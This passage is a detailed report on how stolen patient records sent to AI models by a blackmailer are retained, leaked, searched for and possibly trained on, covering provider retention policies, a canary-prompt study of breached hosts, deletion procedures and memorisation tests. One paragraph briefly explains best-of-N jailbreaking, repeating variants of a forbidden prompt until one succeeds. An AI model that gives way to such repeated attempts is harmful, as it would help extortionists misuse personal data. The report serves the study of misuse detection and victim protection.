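OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for specific models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It must first notify the customer in writing. Withdrawing ZDR could help catch a thief who is still using the account, but it can't recover anything the thief sent before the change.

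### How a criminal gets into such an account

OpenAI checks a business before granting it ZDR, but a thief with the business's API key never goes through that check.

Thieves look for these keys systematically. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment with decoy servers holding fake cloud credentials. Over six days, six rented machines stole 53 of the credentials and tried each one within ten seconds on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos security group studied prompt histories hackers had accidentally exposed online, and that some of the hackers appeared to be using compromised business accounts. The identity-security company Okta describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key.

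None of these reports says whether the stolen accounts had ZDR. Most thieves probably want free computing and don't care about retention settings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that part of the cheap capacity on reseller marketplaces runs on stolen keys, so some criminals may not know they are using a stolen account. A blackmailer who buys discount access there could be sending the clinic's records through an unsuspecting bank's account.

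### The 2026 dispute over who keeps the records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company said in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Older models kept their existing terms.

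Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its examples included best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, and data extortion. A request to rank a spreadsheet of people by their ability to pay could come from a debt collector. It looks suspicious if the same account has also asked for help getting into a clinic's network and for a draft ransom note, but a system that discards each request after checking it can't connect them.

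In June, Anthropic said it would keep data beyond 30 days only if the data was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. Under its later *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a flag from its automated systems is enough. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access. In the clinic's case, a record would have existed until about day 33 under this rule, even if the blackmailer had used a bank's stolen key, and possibly for much longer if the software had flagged it.

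Many businesses objected. One consultant told Forlini (2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*) that companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to Willing (2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. Staff can use that to decide whether to act against the account, but they can't read the prompts unless the customer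 shares them.

Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Each of these protections is optional.

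Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on the Fable models until the system was ready. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Thirty-day retention remains the default for these models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and the temporary ZDR offer covers only a customer's internal business applications.

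The two companies now largely agree that software can spot attacks spread over many requests only if somebody keeps a record. They have changed who keeps it, so a victim would have to ask a different party.

| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts | What the AI company's staff can read | Whom the clinic would have to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Nobody, apart from the exceptions | Nothing, apart from suspected child-abuse images | Nobody |
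| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or a cloud host | Flagged conversations | Anthropic or the cloud host |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI, but only the customer has the key | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | The customer |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | No human review required | The customer |

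Suppose the blackmailer used a key stolen from a bank that keeps its own monitoring records. The clinic's patient list would then be in the bank's cloud storage. The clinic would have no reason to contact the bank, and the AI company might not be able to tell the bank whose records these were, because the company's staff can't read them.

This is better for the patients than ZDR in one respect, because an alert about stolen credentials gives the bank's security staff a strong reason to look at the prompts. They could then recognise the clinic's name and call it. But none of the published descriptions mentions any requirement to do so, and a bank that has just lost control of its account may be reluctant to tell outsiders. The Stack reported that customers set their own retention periods under Anthropic's system, so the bank could also delete the list before the clinic found out about it.

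A thief who has taken over the bank's cloud account may be able to use the AI models and also erase the monitoring records that would serve as evidence, though one who has stolen only an API key normally can't reach the bank's storage. The bank could reduce that risk by keeping the records in a separate account that its everyday administrators can't change.

### Testing the promise with two million fake secrets

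A customer normally can't check whether a provider honours zero data retention (ZDR), because a deleted prompt and a secretly copied one look the same from outside. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, found a way to check this partially and published the results on 19 November 2026 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained secrets that appeared nowhere else, such as a web link, a password or a login key for Amazon's cloud, AWS. The AWS keys worked, but they belonged to empty accounts that recorded every login. If anyone used a key or opened a link, a person or system must have had access to the prompt that contained it, and Dragos could look up which model, reseller and privacy setting the team had used for that prompt.

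The team also mapped the path each prompt took. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the team put the address of an image on Dragos's own server in its prompts, so any system that fetched the image revealed its location. It also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages, which can reveal the route because each company along the way tends to wrap its own message around the one from the company behind it. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

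Attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host AI models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies says a retention setting could not have protected those prompts because the theft happened before the setting took effect. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

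On one marketplace, the seller with the lowest price receives the customer's request and passes it on to a model, so resellers could read prompts without breaking in. Some sellers switched on logging and read the requests. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos's servers with them. Another company was quietly forwarding some of its customers' prompts to the same marketplace, and told Dragos it had stopped.

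Dragos also found a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name, whose systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They opened links from about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the marking seems to have given no protection. Some of those prompts had gone to American hosts that resell the lab's models. In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the lab only the first eight characters of the link, so the rest must have come from a stored copy.

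That copy may not have been the whole prompt. On 24 November the Chinese company MiniMax said its security system had extracted links from some requests, including ZDR ones, stored them in logs and opened some of them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). MiniMax said it had deleted the stored links and switched this off wherever it had confirmed that it was happening. A log like this would contain full links but not the text around them, so a company that kept only the links from the clinic's upload would probably hold nothing about the patients.

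The evidence for the thefts is strong, because each key existed in only one prompt and someone used it. But the study can't show how common such thefts are. Dragos, which sells security services, didn't name the companies, so its findings are hard for outsiders to check. Its bait also catches only thieves who want passwords and links. A thief who copied a list of patients and sold it would not have set off an alarm, so the three breached hosts are best treated as a minimum.

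### Who hears about a leak

Many of the prompts reached their hosts through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to a pool of other companies. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts from its platform and stopped treating 125 endpoints as eligible for ZDR. An endpoint is one host's connection point for one model. Some had failed Dragos's tests, and OpenRouter withdrew ZDR status from others as a precaution. It is adapting Dragos's method to continue testing, and wants hosts to prove that they comply before it restores their ZDR status. It said the research showed no breach of its own systems.

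OpenRouter hasn't named the three hosts. Three companies have published notices, which Cornelißen summarises:

| Company | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake, and intruders used it to download stored samples of prompts | Mainly four days between 24 June and 14 July 2026 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked full protection and could read requests as it processed them | 21 October to 8 November 2026 |
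| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where outsiders may have read or stored them | No dates given |

OpenRouter says it notified every customer who might have been affected. If the blackmailer had sent the clinic's records through one of these hosts, the warning would have gone to the blackmailer, not to the clinic or its patients, even though a second group of criminals might now have the records. According to Constantin, Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with its bait.

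The advice that followed was also written for customers. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of them to assume that any secret they had sent was exposed and to revoke it. That helps a company, which can replace a password in a few minutes, but not a patient whose diagnosis was exposed.

### Cloud hosts and human reviewers

Even without resellers, the company that makes the model may not hold the prompts. When a customer uses one of Anthropic's strongest models through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays with Amazon. When the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, which also runs through Amazon, Anthropic handles the data. A clinic that learned only that the blackmailer had used "Claude on Amazon" wouldn't know which company to write to. Google's cloud, like Bedrock, keeps its own customers' retained data, while Microsoft's customers set retention separately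 for each subscription.

Other companies handle the text only briefly. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt requests sent to its American and European addresses. This gives one more company access to the readable text, though it doesn't mean that Cloudflare stores it.

European data-protection law can require a company to tell others about an erasure, but the company can tell only those it knows about. The bank in the earlier example may know that it uses OpenRouter but not which host answered a particular request on day 3. If the host forwarded the request to another company, as Novita did by mistake, OpenRouter may not know where the data went. Deleting one company's copy then leaves the others in place, and there may be no complete list of where they are.

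Human reviewers can also make copies of users' data. Google's contractors read some Gemini chats, and Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Some of those prompts contained sensitive personal information. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts, so at least some users' text had already reached people who weren't assigned to read it. If a reviewer received the clinic's list, OpenAI could delete its own copy without knowing about any screenshot the reviewer had taken.

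## Finding one victim's data among stored conversations

A provider has to find its own copy of the clinic's records before it can delete or quarantine them. Providers file conversations by account. When a customer asks for deletion, the software looks up the account and removes whatever it holds, without anyone needing to know what the chats were about. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, refused 12,728 of them, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. One reason OpenAI gives for refusals is that it could not verify the account.

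The clinic has no account to verify and knows only what is in the records, so it needs the provider to search the content of chats from everyone who used the service around day 3. In *URGENT*, an unverified post on Google's developer forum, someone asked Google to purge scanned court files that their script had sent to the Gemini API. The writer could list three developer accounts with five projects each, the model, and the dates, 9 to 12 June. Of these details, the clinic has at most a rough date.

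Police run into the same difficulty. OpenAI's policy on police requests requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue" (OpenAI (2025)). In one darknet case, US investigators started from the text instead. The suspect had revealed some ChatGPT prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from Star Trek, and the investigators used them to order OpenAI to hand over the account's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. heise online's *Precedent* calls this the first documented request of its kind. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School asked whether OpenAI can search all accounts for one prompt, how far back it can search, and how much work that takes (Stanford CIS (2025)).

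In the New York Times case, OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million chats for the publishers' work, so it can search at least some chats by content. But it had already gathered that sample, and searching every live chat, backup and log is a much bigger job.

During an investigation, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had made, according to *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). xAI said it had no reliable way to produce such figures for the standalone Grok app and website. X Corp., the sister company that runs the social network X, said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. One non-profit estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised deepfakes in eleven days. Other people can see and report images on X, but an image made in the standalone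 app stays private unless its maker shares a link. The companies ran "sweeps" of Grok's prompts and images for content that broke their rules. Such a sweep can find sexual images without showing whether a particular woman is in them.

After the Grok Build incident, SpaceXAI promised to delete all the data it had received from users, Axios reported, so it avoided having to search for any one person's data. But a provider can't delete all its customers' chat histories to remove one victim's data.

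### What the request forms ask for

OpenAI has a procedure that looks made for the clinic's patients. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* invites requests from anyone, with or without an account. The applicant chooses "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" and supplies:

- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses
- links to the chats that show them
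- detailed reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued document
- a contact email address

OpenAI then weighs the applicant's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers, for example, whether the person has a public role and how sensitive the information is.

A patient could supply the identity document, and a stolen diagnosis should count strongly in favour of removal. But the only chat that shows the diagnosis is in the blackmailer's history, so the patient can't link to it. The patient can't reproduce it either, because pasting records into a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and ChatGPT probably won't produce the diagnosis when asked about the patient. If OpenAI approved the request anyway, it would stop ChatGPT from mentioning the patient (output blocking), but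 the pasted records would stay in storage.

The other three companies offer these routes:

| Company | Open to people without an account? | What the procedure covers | What the company asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Training data and Claude's answers; a separate policy covers other data about non-users | Name, email address, screenshots or details of the answer, the prompt or web addresses |
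| Google | Not stated | Objections to the use of personal data; inaccurate data in Gemini's answers | A request through its Help Centre or the menu below an answer |
| xAI | Yes, in Europe | Access, correction, deletion, restriction and objection | Possibly information to confirm identity |

Anthropic, like OpenAI, asks for evidence of what its model said. Google lets people report a legal issue below a Gemini answer, which helps only someone who can see the answer. The procedure in xAI's European privacy addendum (2025) suits a victim best because it covers deletion and doesn't ask for a link to a chat, but it doesn't explain how staff would find the data. xAI's privacy team had little practice with such requests in 2025. The company counted 65 deletion requests that Californians sent to the team that year, compared with 229,589 downloads that US users made themselves.

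Anthropic's policy for non-users gives people a right to a copy of the personal data Anthropic "processes about you", but a right to delete only data "collected from you". Anthropic would have collected the clinic's records from the blackmailer, so under a literal reading, a patient could get a copy of the stolen record but have no right to have it deleted. European law doesn't limit deletion this way, and Anthropic says people's rights depend on where they live, so the wording probably matters most outside Europe.

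Slow replies can also defeat a request. Under European law, Anthropic allows itself one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. The same deadline applies to Google. If a patient wrote to Google on day 45 and Google took the full month, the reply would come on about day 75. The Gemini API's log would have expired on day 58, so Google could truthfully answer that it held nothing.

### Matching files

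To search by content, the provider needs something to compare with its stored data. Instead of handing over the original file, the victim can supply its hash, or fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. The clinic would run a stolen file through a standard program to get this code and send it to the provider. The provider would compute the same kind of code for every stored file and look for a match. Two files with the same code are almost certainly identical.

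This is an exact hash, so any change to the file produces a completely different one. Deleting one column from a spreadsheet, saving it in another format or copying its rows into a prompt is enough. The clinic's patient database also changes with every appointment, so the clinic would have to hash a backup that matches the file as it was on the day of the theft.

Exact hashes would work best against a criminal who uploads thousands of stolen documents without opening them, but would miss the file fragments that a tool like Claude Code sends.

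### Matching photographs

Photographs change often, because apps shrink and convert them. Perceptual hashes allow for this by giving similar pictures similar codes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ are the best-known systems. PDQ reduces a picture to a small grey version and records its broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the software calculates what *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) calls their perceptual difference:

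$$\delta = \frac{d}{k}$$

Here $d$ is the number of positions where the two codes differ and $k$ is the length of the code. The software reports a match if $\delta$ is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.12, two PDQ codes that differ in 20 of their 256 positions count as a match, because $\delta$ is about 0.08. If they differ in 60 positions, $\delta$ is about 0.23 and the software treats the pictures as different.

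A higher threshold catches more edited copies, but also more unrelated pictures. In tests reported in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), PDQ was nearly perfect on resized and converted images, where the largest difference was only a fifteenth of an acceptable threshold. Cropping and rotation made it much less accurate. Storing extra codes for rotated and mirrored versions helped, but only with a substantially different threshold.

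People who alter pictures on purpose can make them harder still to match. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) describes an experiment on more than a million images in which attackers altered pictures to evade several algorithms, including PDQ. Any threshold loose enough to catch the altered pictures would have produced too many false matches.

When criminals use a model to turn an ordinary photograph of the victim into a sexual image, the model repaints much of the picture, so a fingerprint of the original will probably not match the result. It may well match the photograph the criminal uploaded, which the provider is likely to store in the same chat. The best search would therefore look for the original and then check what the model made from it.

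StopNCII, the main fingerprinting service for adult victims, is designed to check new uploads, not to search stored conversations. The charity SWGfL developed it with Meta. The victim's own phone or computer calculates a code from the picture, so the picture never leaves the device. StopNCII sends the code to partner platforms, which compare it with new uploads. StopNCII warns that cropping, filters and clipping can defeat the match. It uses an exact hash for videos, so even a small edit to a video prevents a match.

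StopNCII accepts only nude or sexual pictures, and the victim must be the adult shown and have a copy. An ordinary holiday photograph therefore doesn't qualify, even if a criminal has used it to make a sexual image. The sexual image does qualify under StopNCII's rules, although Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reported that the service doesn't work for AI-generated images. But the victim may never have received a copy of that image. StopNCII also covers only public-facing platforms, so it can't search a blackmailer's private chats. Google has joined as a partner, but that doesn't establish that it checks uploads to Gemini.

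AI companies already use this technology for images of children. OpenAI told US senators that it checks all image uploads, except those from customers who meet strict conditions, against the hash list of Take It Down, a service for people pictured when they were under 18 (OpenAI). OpenAI says elsewhere that it also uses software from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, to detect abuse images that are not on a list. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers AI companies its own list (IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers*).

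These checks run when someone uploads a picture. To help a victim who comes forward weeks later, the provider would have to compute codes for its stored pictures or keep the codes it computed at upload.

### Matching pasted text

If the blackmailer pastes text from a file, the provider can compare short runs of words instead. "Patient reports chest pain after climbing stairs" contains three overlapping runs of five words, starting with "patient", "reports" and "chest". The clinic would compute a code for each run in its records, the provider would do the same for its stored chats, and software would count the matching codes.

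This method tolerates small edits. A 200-word letter contains 196 five-word runs, and changing one word changes at most five of them. The method fails on translated or thoroughly rewritten text, so it would miss a summary that the model wrote from the records. It also works badly on tables, where deleting one column can break every run that crosses it. Standard wording, such as the opening of every referral letter, has to be removed from the list first, or it will match letters from other clinics.

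Patient lists consist mostly of names and numbers, which are simpler to search for. A common name matches many innocent chats. A record number is much more distinctive, but the search fails if the blackmailer left that column out or the provider's software masked it. The provider also needs to ignore spaces and dashes when it searches, since people write the same number in different ways.

Hashing protects these numbers poorly. A ten-digit record number has only ten billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash all of them to find the one that produces the clinic's code. The provider, or a thief who broke into its systems, could therefore recover the number. A better method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the entries they share without revealing the rest, but running it over a large provider's chats would be slow and expensive.

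The clinic can send the provider 100 randomly chosen records, which would expose only those patients a second time instead of all 40,000. If the blackmailer pasted 2,000 of the 40,000 records, or 5%, the chance that none of the 100 was in the paste is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. That chance rises to about 37% if the blackmailer pasted only 400 records.

### False matches and the privacy of everyone else

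Suppose a provider's users hold a billion conversations a day, and its search wrongly matches one conversation in 100 million. The search would return ten false matches for each day it covered. If the clinic knew only that the upload happened within the past 45 days, the provider would get 450 false matches and perhaps one real one. If the clinic could narrow the upload to two days, the provider would get 20 false matches.

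Scanning every new conversation would produce many more wrong matches. With 1,000 victims' lists on file and the same error rate for each, the provider would wrongly match 10,000 conversations a day. Staff would have to read them, or the provider would have to delete people's chats without checking.

Some chats that matched the clinic's records would belong to people other than the criminals. A patient might paste a test result into a chatbot to ask what it means, or a receptionist might use one to tidy the appointment list. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because these chats would contain the records the clinic was looking for. The search would therefore expose some of the people it was supposed to protect.

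Finding a patient's name in a chat proves much less than finding a child abuse image. Having such an image is almost always a crime, whoever has it, so an accurate match is strong evidence by itself. NCMEC, the US non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, says that services including generative AI should use hashing or image classifiers to find these images (NCMEC's *Briefly*).

Supporters of wider scanning can point out that providers' software already checks conversations for abuse, and that no person needs to read a chat unless the software finds a match for the victim's data. OpenAI says it restricts staff access to users' content and logs every instance. Without a search, the victim's data may stay on file for years.

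One objection is that a tool that can find every chat mentioning a patient can also find every chat mentioning a politician or an abortion clinic. Governments that knew an AI company could run such searches would probably ask for them. EFF, the US digital-rights group, criticises "keyword" warrants, in which police ask a company to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine. The tool also requires the provider to store conversations in a form it can read, which conflicts with zero data retention and with encryption keys that only customers hold.

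For the clinic, a provider could run one search over the days around the theft, without scanning permanently, and open only chats that contained, say, ten or more of the sampled records. That would exclude almost all chats in which patients ask about their own results. The receptionist's chat would still match, but the clinic could identify its own accounts. These limits would help much less for a woman whose former partner uploaded a single photograph, because she has only one item to search for. The provider would have to accept more false matches or risk missing the upload.

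### Records cut off from their account

De-identification makes a complete search harder. A search for a patient's name could find the copy of a Gemini chat that Google made for its reviewers, but that copy wouldn't lead Google to the blackmailer or the blackmailer's other chats. If the police gave Google the right account, Google could delete everything in it and still miss the reviewers' copy. The provider therefore has to search each store separately, even after it has found the account.

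Some chats aren't linked to an account. xAI says that outside the EU and UK it may keep, on an anonymous basis, what people type into Grok without logging in. If the blackmailer used Grok this way, xAI could find the records only by searching the text.

Anthropic says it doesn't link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's information. European law relaxes some duties for a data controller that can't identify the person concerned, but a provider would struggle to rely on this if the text gave the victim's full name and date of birth. Masking those details would protect the victim better, but the victim's own search would then find nothing.

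### Checking who is asking

The provider must also verify that the person asking is the victim. Providers normally do this through the account, for example by emailing the address on it, so someone without an account has to prove their identity another way. Under xAI's privacy policy, people who cannot prove who they are may be unable to use some of their rights, according to ConductAtlas.

In the clinic's case, the blackmailer could do this almost as well as a patient, because the stolen files contain names, addresses and dates of birth, and perhaps scans of identity cards. Posing as a patient, the blackmailer could ask for a copy of the patient's data, or ask whether the provider holds any, to find out whether it has noticed the crime. The blackmailer could also request deletion to destroy the evidence.

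If a provider quarantines records instead of erasing them, an impostor gains little from a deletion request, so the identity check can be lighter. StopNCII doesn't check identity documents. It asks people to submit only pictures of themselves, and partner platforms review matching images before they act. A provider could similarly review the blackmailer's chat before acting, since a request to rank patients by what they would pay for silence is good evidence of a crime, whoever reported it. Handing over the contents is riskier and justifies a much stricter check.

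Strict checks are also a problem for the clinic. Anthropic requires anyone acting for another person to show evidence of authority, and OpenAI may ask for it. Using these procedures for all its patients might require 40,000 authorisations, and to get them the clinic would have to tell every patient about a chat that nobody has found yet. It would be easier for the provider to treat the clinic's report as a crime report and confirm it by calling the clinic's published phone number.

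## How uploaded data reaches model training, and what the model keeps

The provider may already be preparing the blackmailer's chat for training while the clinic is still trying to persuade it to search for the clinic's records. That depends first on a setting in the blackmailer's account.

### The blackmailer's consent

AI companies generally train on chats from personal accounts but not on business customers' data. OpenAI trains by default on chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

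Anthropic was the last of the six to do so. It trained only on the chats of people who had opted in until August 2025, when it rewrote its privacy policy (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025). Existing users had until 8 October to choose a setting, and after that they had to choose one to keep using Claude (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025).

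The account holder makes this choice, so the blackmailer can consent on behalf of 40,000 patients by leaving the default setting unchanged. Google asks Gemini users to upload only content they have rights to, and not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The patients don't see this advice, and a blackmailer will ignore it.

A criminal who uses a temporary or incognito chat to leave few traces may accidentally protect the patients, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep those chats out of training. API traffic is also excluded by default. Claude Code follows the user's personal setting on a personal plan and the commercial terms through the API, so what happened to the stolen files in the August 2025 case depended partly on which kind of account the extortionist had opened. OpenAI lets organisations opt in to sharing their API traffic for training, and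 that choice also applies to a thief using an organisation's stolen API key.

Switching training off doesn't stop every use of a chat:

| Service | Can a personal user refuse training? | What the company may still use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Whole conversations on which the user gives feedback; sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work |
| Claude app | Yes | Flagged chats; chats the user reports or rates |
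| Gemini app | Yes, by turning off "Keep Activity" | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data made from chats |
| Grok app | Yes, except for some people who haven't logged in | Feedback |
| Meta AI | No, according to PolitiFact | – |

Feedback is the easiest exception to trigger. If the blackmailer had turned training off but pressed thumbs-down because ChatGPT refused to rank the patients, OpenAI could train on the entire conversation, including the pasted records.

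### From the chat to a training run

Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that software unlinks chats from the user's account before they are used for training, and filters out or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) promises only "steps to reduce the amount of personal information". Of the policies that King and colleagues compared, only Microsoft's named the details it removes from chats, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Microsoft also excluded the contents of uploaded files from training and tried to blur faces in images.

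The filter is the step that matters most to the patients, because removing the link to the account protects only the blackmailer. A good filter would remove their names and phone numbers but might leave "woman, 34, the only vet in the village, HIV-positive". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how often its filter misses something. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

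The company then trains a model on the filtered text. Training usually moves in stages from an enormous general collection to smaller, more specialised sets. A run can last for weeks, and deleting the chat during a run doesn't remove it from that run.

Anthropic says that if the user deletes the chat or turns the setting off, the company won't use that chat in future training, but the data stays in runs already in progress and in finished models. Suppose a run that includes the blackmailer's chat starts on day 30. If the clinic reports the crime on day 45 and Anthropic removes the chat on day 50, the run continues with the patients' records in it, and the model that comes out a month or two later has learned from them.

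If nobody deletes the chat, Anthropic could keep a training copy until about day 1,830 under its five-year limit. The terms don't specify whether Anthropic also excludes a chat from future training when it bans the account or when a victim asks.

OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise is weaker in one respect, because it leaves out copies already de-identified for training. If OpenAI made its training copy on day 5 and the blackmailer deleted the chat on day 10, the copy would stay, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) sets no date for deleting it. The policy for the rest of the world has the same exception, according to ConductAtlas' *Post-Deletion Data Retention*. Opting out of training at OpenAI covers only new conversations, whereas Anthropic also stops using earlier ones.

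### Flagged chats and safety training

Anthropic may use a flagged chat for training even if the user has opted out, and the blackmailer's chat will probably be flagged.

Anthropic has described this exception in different ways. In December 2024 it said that flagged chats could improve its abuse-detection systems but not its models, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024). Its help article says it may train models "for use by our Safeguards team". The privacy policy, as ConductAtlas' *AI Model Training Using Inputs and Outputs* quoted it in March 2026, refers more broadly to "model improvement" and lists advancing AI safety research as one purpose. Under that wording, Anthropic could plausibly use the clinic's records to train something other than an abuse detector.

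The difference affects the risk to patients. An abuse classifier reads a chat and returns a score, so it can't reveal a patient's diagnosis to a user, but a language model that writes text might. Safety researchers need realistic examples of extortion, because a detector trained only on invented ones would probably miss real cases. But the detector could learn what the crime looks like just as well if fake patient records replaced the real ones in those examples. Anthropic's terms don't require that substitution.

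Google's limit on training is unclear. When a user turns off Keep Activity, Google says it doesn't train its AI models on later chats unless the user sends feedback. It still uses those chats to protect the service and the public, and it lists updating safety classifiers among its protective uses of Gemini data. A classifier is an AI model, so the two statements are consistent only if "AI models" in the first refers only to generative models.

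### What it would take to keep the records out

A provider can remove a chat from its training sets only if it knows which sets contain it. Data lineage is a record of which data source was used in which training run. In a simple version, every chat gets a code, every training set has a list of the codes in it, and the log of each run lists the sets used. When the clinic's report leads staff to the blackmailer's chat, they can look up its code, remove the chat from future sets and see which existing models were trained on it.

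De-identification makes recall harder because it deliberately removes this kind of link. Anthropic says it doesn't link its training data to individuals, but it also promises to leave deleted chats out of future training. To do that, it must either keep some connection between a chat and its training copy or rebuild its training sets from chats that still exist. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it, which is consistent with its refusal to delete de-identified copies.

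One compromise is to compute the code from the chat's internal number with a secret key that the training team can't access. Researchers could then work with the data without knowing whose account it came from. A small privacy team could still trace a chat when it had to, which makes the account holder less anonymous.

An easier compromise is to record only the dates each training set covers. The clinic could then see which models might have trained on a chat from day 3, but not which of them did.

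The provider also needs to filter out flagged sessions by account, because a classifier may miss some of the blackmailer's chats. Removing every chat in a banned account from the training sets would also remove the ones the classifier missed.

Flags and bans take time, however, so the provider would also need to wait before using new chats. With a 30-day pause, the blackmailer's chat could enter a run from day 33, 12 days before the clinic hears about it. With a 90-day pause, the chat couldn't enter a run until day 93, which would give the clinic 48 days to report it. The model would be trained on slightly older conversations, but that seems a small drawback for a company willing to keep training copies for five years.

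None of these controls helps once a model has trained on the chat. The remaining risk depends on how much of the text the model could reproduce.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Most of what a model learns from a document is general. It might learn how doctors write referral letters without retaining any particular letter. Anthropic says that models "do not store text like a database", and it trains Claude not to repeat personal data it may have picked up in training. But a model can still memorise some passages, and that training changes its answers without removing what it memorised.

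Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced one of the standard tests in 2019. A developer plants a made-up secret in the training data, such as "Ana Lund's access code is 4821". After training, the developer asks how likely the model finds this code compared with every other code of the same form, and ranks them. The secret's exposure is

$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

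where $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets and $\text{rank}(s)$ is the position of the real one, with 1 as the most likely. There are 10,000 four-digit codes. If 4821 ranks first, its exposure is about 13.3, the highest possible, and an attacker who tries codes in the model's order gets it on the first guess. If it ranks 40th, its exposure is about 8. If it ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1, and the model has told the attacker almost nothing. A code that the model has never seen scores about 1.4 on average.

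An extraction attack is a more direct test. The attacker tries to make the model write out its training data, usually by giving it the words that came just before the secret. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a string as *k*-eidetic if an attacker can extract it and it appears in at most *k* training documents. A patient's number that occurs in only one pasted file and can be extracted would be 1-eidetic, the worst kind of memorisation for privacy. The paper uses a benchmark of 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the training data of GPT-Neo, a small open model.

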